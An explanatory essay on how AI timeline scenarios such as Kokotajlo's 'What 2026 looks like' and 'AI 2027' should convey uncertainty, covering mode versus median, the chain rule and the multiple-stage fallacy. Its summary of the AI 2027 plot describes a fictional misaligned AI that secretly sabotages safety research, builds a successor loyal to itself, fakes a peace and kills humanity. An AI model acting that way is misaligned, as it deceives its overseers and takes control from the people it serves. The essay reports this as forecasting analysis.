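# How AI timeline scenarios can show several possible futures without making any of them seem more likely than it is

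## What does an AI timeline scenario claim about the future?

An AI timeline scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years, with events in order and usually dated. In most scenarios, the main event is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the field, a "timeline" is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. A scenario includes a timeline but also describes what causes events to happen, including who builds the system, what it can do, and which governments notice and when.

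The best-known AI timeline scenario is *AI 2027*, published in 2025, which follows a runaway acceleration of AI research to two endings. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written one before. Most of the period covered by that earlier scenario has now passed, so it is a good example of what a scenario commits its writer to claiming.

### A history of 2022 to 2026, written in 2021

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described each year from 2022 to 2026 as if he were living in it. He posted the essay on the forum LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued this way through 2026. Each year's events are therefore his guess at what follows if the earlier years went as written. The chance that his 2024 happens, assuming his 2023 did, is a conditional probability.

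In the story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun to talk to but erratic. Hype is intense in 2023 and fades in 2024. By 2025, developers focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before they answer, in what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies" of cooperating components. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. By then, propaganda and censorship have split the internet into hostile territories.

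Much of this happened. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him year by year. She credited him with predicting the hype of 2023, AI revenue large enough to cover training costs, and the assistants of 2026. His "bureaucracies" look much like the agent frameworks developers now use, in which several copies of a model call one another and check one another's work.

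Kokotajlo also got some predictions wrong. The chip shortage did not ease in 2024, because new factories took longer to build than he had assumed. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he had expected the chip battle in 2024. His biggest miss was on the wave of AI propaganda. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he added that nobody outside the bot farms can measure how much of it there is. Some other claims were half right. For example, he predicted that AI agents would arrive in 2025 after developers trained language models on games, above all Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The agents came roughly on time, but developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research, and games played almost no part.

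*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025) grades 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. Across the three years, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share of fully correct claims fell as the scenario moved further from its starting point, from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical claims seemed to the grader more accurate than claims about society.

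That is impressive for 2021, but the numbers are rough. One person chose which sentences counted as predictions, including "the hype is building", and graded them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. People are also more likely to grade a story that has aged well. And the verdicts are less stable than they look in a table. The grader ranked the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive hits, but a year later Collier listed it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

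In *What 2026 looks like*, Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that he knew of no other story with as much detail that was clearly more plausible. He still expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account. Plausibility here means how consistent a story is, both internally and with what people already know. The most plausible of many detailed stories can still be very improbable, just as the most common surname in a country may belong to only one person in a hundred.

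Many readers missed the essay's second claim, because Kokotajlo never finished the chapter on 2027. He explained in a later comment under the essay that AI takes over that year in his draft, because the trends he had based the story on led there. He thought that many people who expected advanced AI to be twenty or more years away had found the details of the published part about right, without seeing that the story was leading to a timeline they rejected.

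### What a scenario is for

Futures researchers have never agreed on what "scenario" means. Börjeson and colleagues (2006) note in *Scenario types and techniques* that it can mean either a possible future state or the course of events that leads to one, and that early scenario developers such as Kahn and Wiener would have refused to use the word for predictions. For AI timelines, the relevant sense is a description of how the future might unfold, with causes and events in order. A storyline is a single sequence of events in a scenario, from start to end. If the writer continues the story in more than one way after a stated event or decision, each path is a branch. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has one storyline and no branches.

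Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. AI scenarios include all three types.

A predictive scenario, such as *What 2026 looks like*, sets out what the writer expects to happen. An exploratory scenario sets out something that could happen. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures that officials can use to test policies. A prescriptive scenario, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, sets out what should happen. Its writers call it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

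What counts as failure depends on a scenario's purpose. The five British scenarios may still have been useful even if none of them comes about, and GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements from them. A prescriptive scenario fails if nobody could carry it out. Only predictive scenarios are called into question simply because events turn out differently. In practice, writers mix the kinds. *AI 2040* recommends a delay, but it also makes the unqualified prediction that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

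Predictive scenarios are also the ones that readers most easily mistake for science fiction. In Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo answers that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, whereas a scenario forecast is an honest attempt to guess what will happen. In his 2021 essay, he wrote that most stories are "written backwards", with the author starting from an ending and arranging events to reach it, while he started from the present and asked at each step what would really come next. He began the essay for a workshop where some participants also worked forward from the present and others wrote about a character's day in 2035.

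The distinction between writing a story forward and writing it backward is fair, but the results can look identical to a reader. Telling them apart is even harder when the writers want an audience. Kokotajlo told Sun that Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging, while the events remained the team's best guess.

### The likeliest year and the middle year

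Strictly speaking, a forecast is a claim about the future that has a probability and that someone can later check. Prose scenarios contain few forecasts. But a writer who gives a date for the arrival of AGI has, or should have, a probability distribution in mind, which is a list of all the possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 100%. The numbers below are invented.

| Year in which AGI arrives | Probability | Probability that it has arrived by the end of the year |
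|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 | 7% | 70% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 30% | – |

The mode is the most likely value, here the year 2028. The last row has a higher probability, but it covers decades. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, here 2030, when the running total passes one half. Someone who believes this table can truthfully say that 2028 is the most likely year for AGI and that there is a 70% chance AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2028.

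The same table also gives conditional probabilities. If 2028 ends without AGI, the first two rows are ruled out and 70 points remain. The row for 2029 holds 15 of them, so its probability rises from 15% to about 21%, only because two years have passed without AGI.

The most likely arrival date for AGI (the mode) comes before the median because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be late by any amount, which gives the distribution a long tail on one side. Writing a scenario step by step also tends to favour early dates. At each step the writer picks the most likely continuation, which usually doesn't include any particular delay, such as a war, a failed training run or a shortage of electricity. But it can still be likely that at least one delay will occur.

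Kokotajlo's own essay, for example, was first titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (kokotajlod, 2021). Strictly, a storyline cannot be a median, because whole futures, unlike years, have no natural order in which one could be the middle. The story also ran ahead of his median, which he later put at around 2029, two years after the takeover in his unfinished draft. *AI 2027* again set its story close to the most likely year, as Eli Lifland, a member of its team, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

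All of this depends on what AGI means, and people define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. The paper also shows how much a forecast date can depend on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that somebody put the machines to work. A scenario that gives a year for AGI without saying what the system can do leaves most of its claim unspecified.

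### The price of detail

A scenario needs particular events to be concrete. Each detail that wasn't already certain lowers the probability that the whole scenario comes true, yet readers may find a detailed scenario more believable than a bare one.

In the invented table, AGI in 2028 has a probability of 20%. Suppose the story adds that an American company builds it, which has an 80% chance if AGI does arrive that year. The probability of both is 16%, so adding a plausible detail has made the story a fifth less likely. A claim that joins two or more others in this way is a conjunction. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

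Scenario writers include some details only because the story needs them. A story about American AI policy after the 2028 election needs a president, so *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance win. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and "just picked the best guess". He said the probability of "literally this scenario" is extremely small. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he thinks it is valuable to game things out in detail even when the particular hypothesis is unlikely.

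A scenario is valuable partly for what its writer learns by writing it. In 2021, when Kokotajlo's story reached the point where hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, he wondered what the chatbots would say when people asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would first train them to give dull denials and that users would push for something more interesting. Looking back with Collier, he called this partly right and said he had thought of the question only because he was writing the story. In a stranger example, from the war games that fed into *AI 2027*, players had their advanced AI build a reliable lie detector. Two rival governments could then question each other's leaders about whether they were keeping a treaty, which allowed treaties that had not been possible before. The same device exposed disloyal officials at home and set off a coup.

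Writing things out also exposes empty proposals. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI". The phrase sounds good, but writing down who does what, and in which year, may reveal that the person had no plan or that the plan rested on a bad analogy.

Scenarios also help critics. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, can talk past each other for a long time. If each writes even a page with dates, they can see where their stories diverge and roughly when they will find out who was right. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, hoped that the scenario would at least get people "talking specifics about why they disagree". Kokotajlo was blunter in 2021, saying that anyone who later wanted to hold his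 story's errors against him should first produce an equally detailed one of their own from the same year.

These are good reasons to write scenarios, though the evidence for them comes mostly from people who enjoy writing them. Writing a scenario helps the writer discover things, and the result gives expert critics something specific to criticize, but an ordinary reader who has seen only one vivid story risks becoming overconfident in it. Kokotajlo's remedy is to publish more stories, so that people see many branching futures instead of one. His team ran a contest to collect some, but it drew only about fifteen entries, and he thought most of them were poor.

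## Why was AI 2027 read as a prediction for 2027?

Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast episode about the team's next scenario. Many readers and several newspapers concluded that the authors had predicted superhuman AI for 2027. None of the authors thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of that year, but they had said so mostly in places where few people would look.

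### The story and its fork

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has trained Agent-1, a model with many skills whose main purpose is to speed up AI research. In early 2026, AI helps the company improve its algorithms 50% faster, so a week of research yields what would take a week and a half without AI. China, short of chips, pools its researchers around a single company, DeepCent. Early in 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

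From then on AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. OpenBrain's systems outdo the best human coders in March 2027. By June the company makes a year of algorithmic progress every month. By September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed and makes a year of progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned: its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the unaltered model had been secretly sabotaging it. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee has to decide whether to keep going or slow down, and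 the story splits at that decision.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, later agree to a sham peace, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026) and switches to a safer way of building AI. Humans stay in control, though perhaps only a few of them, a result Alexander called "technofeudalism" in *Introducing AI 2027*.

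The team wrote the race ending first and considered it the more plausible of the two. Then they went back to the committee's decision and looked for a way things could go well from there, which was harder. Eli Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for some time to write a version in which humanity got more than two or three extra months to make its AI safe, but they could not make the politics believable. The ending they published therefore relies on a lot of luck.

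Lifland thought the second ending was worth having because it showed what success might look like and which decisions it would depend on. Another reason he gave was the team's worry that, with only one ending, readers would think the authors "more confident than we were".

AI 2027's second ending conveys uncertainty only about whether humanity survives. Both endings share the same story up to October 2027, by which time AI has already overtaken the best human researchers, and the slowdown in the second ending lasts only a few months. Someone who reads both therefore learns almost nothing about how unsure the authors were of the year, which is the part newspapers later got wrong.

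### What the authors believed in April 2025

The team began its first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. AGI here means AI that outperforms top human experts at practically every cognitive task. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records the change and his main reason, an argument from benchmark results that Lifland was developing with another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic. Lifland's median was 2031.

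Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year, and Lifland told AXRP that everyone on the team saw it as the most likely year or close to it. Someone can hold both views without contradiction, as the invented table in the previous section showed. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which AI advances faster than in about four-fifths of the futures the team considered possible.

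When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, the team kept the story in 2027, partly because 2027 was still his mode and partly, Alexander admitted, "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland said much the same to AXRP. The team could adjust the figures for computing power without changing the plot, but moving the arrival of AGI by a year, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting. For example, a one-year delay would have put the Oversight Committee's decision in October 2028, in the last weeks of a presidential election campaign. Averaging the authors' dates would have required similar rewriting, and the team had in any case agreed that the scenario should represent Kokotajlo's view.

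In the first footnote of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland did explain that their medians were "somewhat longer" than the story's date and that the story showed "something like our mode". Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". AI 2027 also warned, in a box just before the 2027 chapters, that its forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than what followed.

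But the main text also gave readers reasons to treat 2027 as a prediction. The introduction called the scenario "our best guess" and stated that the goal was "predictive accuracy". The box that warned of growing uncertainty also described AI's progress during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, as "roughly our median guess". The authors seem to have meant the pace. Once AI reached the first level, a year was roughly their median estimate for the rest, though they thought it might go five times faster or slower. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean that 2027 was the median year, and would have had to open a footnote to learn that it wasn't.

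### From most likely year to deadline

By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying publicly that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and his own estimate was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the introduction explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. They finished a new forecasting model in December, and press coverage followed in January.

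The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has the same headline as a *Guardian* report, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) treated the year as a deadline. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* acknowledged that the scenario recognised uncertainty but called 2027 its "central estimate", which is closer to a median than a mode. In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a sceptical blogger wrote that the paper "explores (or 'predicts')" an AI explosion.

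The worst misreading came from the magazine *Inc*, whose article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by claiming that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In *AI 2027*, the mass killing happens in 2030, and only in one of the endings.

In a clarification that January, the team sorted the errors into three kinds. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median. Others attributed dates from the new model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings by default at the time. The AI Futures Project found this last mistake in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*.

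The medians in this table come from the clarification, and the later modes from Lifland's interview with AXRP.

| AGI forecast | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median became a little over two years later, and his most likely year became one or two years later. The delay looks like more than three years if his old most likely year is compared with his new median, and more than seven if it is compared with Lifland's new median. Most of that seven-year gap is a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland that existed before the scenario came out.

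The press coverage also made the change look like a sudden retreat, although Kokotajlo's median had begun to move later before anyone outside the project had read the scenario. His previous revisions had been much larger and had brought the date closer. In early 2020 his median was around 2050 (the team inferred this from a probability he had given for 2040), and by that November it was about 2030.

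It is hard to blame journalists alone. The AI Futures Project called comparing the mode with the median wrong "but tricky", because the team had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A reporter in January 2026 had a famous title that included 2027 and a recent statement from the lead author that mentioned 2030, so subtracting one year from the other was an understandable mistake.

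### The separate argument about the model

Some of the best-known criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its forecasting model rather than its choice of date. The team published research supplements alongside the story, including one that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmer faster and more cheaply. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through that model's code and concluded that its structure was badly flawed.

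One version of the model extrapolates the "time horizon" of AI systems, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The horizon has been doubling at a fairly steady rate. The team gave substantial weight to a curve on which it speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Added up for ever, these times come to a finite total:

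4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, an AI's time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. titotal pointed out that the date is the same whatever the starting time horizon, even if today's AI systems could do only a nanosecond of human work. The result therefore depends heavily on the 10% figure, but the original model included no uncertainty about it, and titotal found the reasons given for it weak.

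Lifland told AXRP that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards eventually. That seems right if such an AI is possible, but it leaves open when the curve bends and how sharply. Lifland acknowledged that choosing the curve's shape is among the method's biggest weaknesses. He originally gave a 45% probability to a curve that speeds up, 45% to steady doubling and the rest to something slower. In the later model he gave about 90% to speeding up, but with a wide range for how strongly.

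He agreed with some of titotal's specific objections and changed the model, but rejected the view that forecasts of this kind have little value. In July 2025 he moved his own AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024, not from the model, so none of this settles whether it was a fair date for the story. He thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks, and that much more training on long tasks might be enough to fix this. METR published its trend later. The team finished its timelines forecast late in the project, and Lifland described it as mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". The takeoff supplement did influence how far apart the milestones fell, but the year had already been chosen.

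Most readers could not have known that. They saw a dated story with charts and simulations attached, and would naturally assume that the simulations had produced the date. The charts also showed earlier dates than Lifland himself expected. The two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being wrong. titotal suspected that people took the scenario so seriously because it combined a gripping story with rigorous-looking research, a criticism that applies even if every equation in the model is sound.

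### Is the most likely year a fair date for a story?

On discussion forums, critics asked why the team had not chosen a later year. One author's median forecast was 2028 and another's was 2031, so a story set in 2029 or 2030 seemed the obvious compromise. One commenter found it slightly disingenuous to use the mode, the single most likely year. Others expected that if 2027 ended without AGI, the public would remember a failed prediction and ignore the warning that came with it.

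One co-author replied that using the mode is acceptable if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the writer's distribution and the writer is open about it. The AI Futures Project also says it stressed its uncertainty several times in the original text.

The choice of the mode is easier to defend than the critics allowed. A story has to happen in some year, and any year the authors picked would probably have been wrong. The median has one real advantage, which is that it is the date with the smallest expected distance from the truth, so it suits someone who must plan around a single date. The mode has the best chance of being exactly right. It also suits a storyline better, because a story set in 2030 would have had to invent particular delays to fill the extra years. (The price is a future that runs more smoothly than real ones do.)

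But a published story keeps its date even when its authors change their minds. By early 2026 Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which put the story near the early end of his own range.

The team did less well on openness. Its statements about uncertainty were accurate, and the footnote about the mode was the first on the page. The team later moved it from the introduction to the title because critics complained that it was easy to miss. But only people who visit the site see the footnote, so most people who heard about *AI 2027* from a headline or a friend saw no forecast except the year in the title.

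In an internal survey of possible names, Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 essay, and his second was "Crunchtime 2027". He later thought that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than "AI 2027". Lifland told AXRP that people had focused on the date more than the team expected, partly because of the name. He did not especially regret this, because many people had come to believe that AGI could arrive quickly, which was roughly the team's message. Some, though, fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median.

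That is a reasonable trade if the aim is to get people's attention, but it means the misreading resulted partly from the team's own choice. The team has since put another year in a title, *AI 2040*, but this one is the year superintelligence would arrive under the plan the team recommends.

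## How probable can a detailed storyline be?

Kokotajlo thought *AI 2027* had almost no chance of happening exactly as written. Two rules of probability show roughly why. But people can misuse these rules by splitting a future into so many steps that it looks nearly impossible.

### Multiplying along a story

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. In 300 of them, a government takes control of its country's leading AI company (event A). In some of those 300, the company's chief executive also resigns (event B). However often that happens, the futures with both events can't number more than 300, because each of them is already one of the futures with A. So:

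P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

According to the conjunction rule, the probability that events A and B both happen is at most the probability of A. The two probabilities are equal only if B is certain to happen whenever A does. The same reasoning applies to B, and to any number of events, so a storyline can be no more probable than its least probable event.

Lifland told AXRP that the goals of a future AI are very hard to predict, but that the *AI 2027* team forced itself to pick some. In the story, the AI starts to value things that help with almost any goal, such as power and resources, for their own sake. Speaking from memory, Lifland put the probability of this outcome at perhaps 10% or 20%. The full storyline includes this outcome, so it can't be more probable than that, however likely the rest is.

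To find out how far below the ceiling a story lies, we need conditional probabilities. If the chief executive resigns in 240 of the 300 futures with a takeover, the probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is 80%. The probability of both events is 240 in 1,000, or 24%, which is 30% × 80%. Repeating this for a longer series of events gives the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

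The probability of a storyline is the product of the probabilities of its events, where each event's probability assumes that all the earlier events have happened. If a storyline has ten events and each has a conditional probability of 0.9, the whole storyline has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each has a conditional probability of 0.8, the total falls to about 11%.

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
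|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A writer can therefore be 90% sure of every step in a ten-step story and still expect the story not to happen. To think the story more likely than not, the writer would have to be more than 93% sure of each step. Few claims about AI companies and governments several years from now deserve that much confidence, and *AI 2027* has far more than ten events.

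### How multiplying can give too low an answer

The chain rule gives the exact probability of a storyline only if each event's probability is conditional on the events before it. Suppose AI progress over the next decade has a 50% chance of being fast and a 50% chance of being slow. Ten milestones each have a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, so each has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying those ten overall probabilities gives about 0.1%, but this ignores the milestones' shared dependence on the speed of progress.

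The correct answer is about 17%. All ten milestones happen in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the fast futures, which make up half of all futures. The slow half adds almost nothing. The first calculation is too low by a factor of nearly 180 because the milestones are evidence for one another. Once the first has happened, progress is probably fast, so the probability of the second rises from 50% to 82%. Once the first three have happened, the probability of the fourth is close to 90%.

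Another mistake is to multiply steps that the outcome doesn't need. The chain rule gives the probability of one route, but most outcomes have several:

P(outcome) = P(outcome by this route) + P(outcome by any other route)

Lifland told the podcast AXRP that the bioweapon in the race ending of *AI 2027* was one mechanism the team had picked. He thought humanity's loss of control was already settled by then, and he gave less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in that position would kill everyone. Multiplying the probabilities of every step up to the bioweapon gives the probability of that storyline, but the probability that AI takes control could be much higher.

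Splitting an event into many steps can also make it seem less likely than it is, because people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and someone presents it as 24 steps that must all succeed. Each step would need an average probability of 99.6% for the total to be 90%. Most people would consider 95% confident enough, which brings the total down to 29%.

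Critics of multiplying many probabilities together call these errors the "multiple-stage fallacy". The best-known argument about the fallacy in AI forecasting is over an estimate of 0.4%.

### Ten steps to 2043

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, entered an essay contest on the future of AI. They divided the path to "transformative AGI" (AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less) into ten steps to estimate the probability of reaching it by 2043.

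| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
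| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to about 1%, and the other five steps reduce that by a little more than half. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework with ten probabilities to multiply is "almost fated to produce low odds". They thought a sceptic should check for two errors, ignoring parallel routes and using unconditional probabilities, and believed they had avoided both.

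They had a fair defence against the charge of making the second error, because they had stated every probability as conditional on the earlier steps. Some of their numbers depended heavily on that condition. For example, they would have put massive growth in chip production well below 46% if they had not assumed a world already close to AGI. When the argument came up again in a discussion of *AI 2027*, one commenter complained that "fallacy" had become a way of saying "I disagree with your probabilities".

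But an estimate labelled conditional may not actually take the earlier steps into account. The 30% risk of derailment by war rested largely on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. By that point, the calculation has already assumed massive growth in chip production, so Taiwan would probably matter much less. When a critic raised this, one of the pair called it a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on where factories are today. The 16% for running costs has a similar problem. If the algorithms for AGI already existed, companies would presumably use them to design better software and chips, which would lower those costs.

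Some of the conditions were also unclear. The first five steps together already amount to transformative AGI, so it is hard to see what a war could derail afterwards. The pair explained that they meant a war in a world that would otherwise be on track. That is reasonable to estimate, but it isn't the same as the probability of a war's effects once the first five steps have happened. One prominent critic said they still didn't understand what the 70% was a probability of.

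The list of steps also drew objections, because success in one area can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. The same critic compared the method to adding up five random quantities and asking whether the total will be above average. The chance is one half, but requiring every quantity to be above its own average gives 1 in 32.

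Another critic noticed that the list had five ways for the world to fall off track and none for it to get back on. They suggested adding an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. Giving each a 5% chance raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. One of the pair agreed that including such events was very reasonable and gives much higher numbers. The critic also pointed out a weakness in the new figure. If the world has only a 1% chance of being on track, most of the other futures may miss by decades, and a boom wouldn't speed up progress enough to make up for that.

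"Fallacy" is too strong a word for a correct rule that people often apply badly. There is also little evidence that multiplying stages generally gives answers that are too low. The name comes from an essay with two examples. One was Nate Silver's six-stage analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which turned out badly wrong. The other was about cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, which nobody can check yet. Still, 0.4% is hard to accept as the probability of transformative AGI by 2043. It is closer to the probability of one demanding route to it, and some of the conditions are doubtful even for that route.

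### An exact story and "something like this"

Every exact future is improbable, including the one that will happen. Similarly, any particular thirteen-card bridge hand has a probability of about 1 in 635 billion, yet every player is dealt one. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, made a similar point to Lifland, saying that however the world turns out, it will include many unlikely details. Lifland agreed and said the team had tried to write what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as when AGI arrives, whether it is misaligned and how far governments get involved, and had accepted unlikely details elsewhere.

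So a scenario can be used to claim that its exact storyline will happen, or to make the much weaker claim that the future will follow one of a class of similar storylines. The probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of the separate storylines in it, so two hundred storylines with a probability of 0.2% each give the class a probability of 40%.

Critics can't dismiss a scenario just by showing that its exact story is very improbable. But a writer who defends it by saying that "something like this" will happen has to explain which outcomes would count. Otherwise, the writer can later treat every resemblance as a success, and a critic can treat every difference as a failure.

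The numbers in the next table are made up. The first line reuses the 55% from the distribution in the first section, and each later line adds a claim to the ones above it.

| Claim | Probability, given the lines above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the end of 2030 | 55% | 55% |
| It arrives less than a year after AI takes over coding | 60% | 33% |
| An American company builds it | 80% | 26% |
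| China has stolen an earlier version of the company's AI | 15% | 4% |
| The theft took place in a February | 8% | 0.3% |

A reader who says they expect something like this story could mean any of these lines, so their claim might have a probability of 55% or 0.3%.

To make the claim testable, the writer has to say in advance which features must hold and which are only there for the story. Here the first two lines might be the claim, while the company's nationality and the theft are free to vary. Each required feature then needs a date and a threshold that a stranger could apply. "AI takes over coding" is too loose, because AI already writes much of the code at some companies. "The company could dismiss all its human programmers without slowing down" is better, though still hard for outsiders to check. If there are many features, the writer also has to specify whether all of them must hold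 or only some, such as four out of five.

A narrow class of futures is more likely to be wrong than a broad one, but the reader learns more if it is right. Writers may be tempted to choose a class so broad that it can hardly be wrong, such as "AI becomes much more capable and governments respond." That is very probable, but it would also be true of futures that have almost nothing else in common with the story.

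### Why the likeliest path is unusually quiet

Even with a well-defined class, the writer has to choose one storyline to represent it. A writer who picks the most likely event at each step tends to leave out delays, and also leaves out surprises. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary happening. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a writer using this method will never include it.

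Over a story of three years, the chance of 36 months with nothing extraordinary is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%, if the months are independent. The chance of at least one extraordinary event is therefore about 67%. The quiet story is still the most probable single sequence. A sequence with one event in, for example, month 14 and none in the others has a probability of only about 1%:

0.03 × 0.97³⁵ ≈ 0.01

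But there are 36 such sequences, one for each month in which the event could happen, and together they have a probability of about 37%. So exactly one extraordinary event is more likely than none, even though each of these sequences is much less likely than the quiet path. Futures with two or more events make up the remaining probability.

This calculation treats extraordinary events as independent. If they tend to cluster, because one crisis sets off another, more of the 36-month periods will contain no such events and the 67% will be too high. The general problem remains, though.

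Lifland said the team had tried to avoid a story that was too normal but probably hadn't gone far enough. He thought perhaps they should have "sampled more crazy things happening". To do this, a writer could list some possible shocks with rough probabilities and roll dice for each month of the story. The result would be more typical of real futures than a story without shocks, but its particular shocks would almost certainly be wrong. Lifland recognized that critics could then point to an absurd-looking detail. That risk seems worth taking if the writer tells readers that the shock was chosen by rolling dice.

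### Why medians cannot be subtracted

Median dates can also mislead a writer who uses them to set the pace of a story. In early 2026, Lifland's median for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all of a company's human programmers, was 2032, and his median for AGI was 2035. He told AXRP that his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. The median dates are three years apart because he was adding two distributions with long tails.

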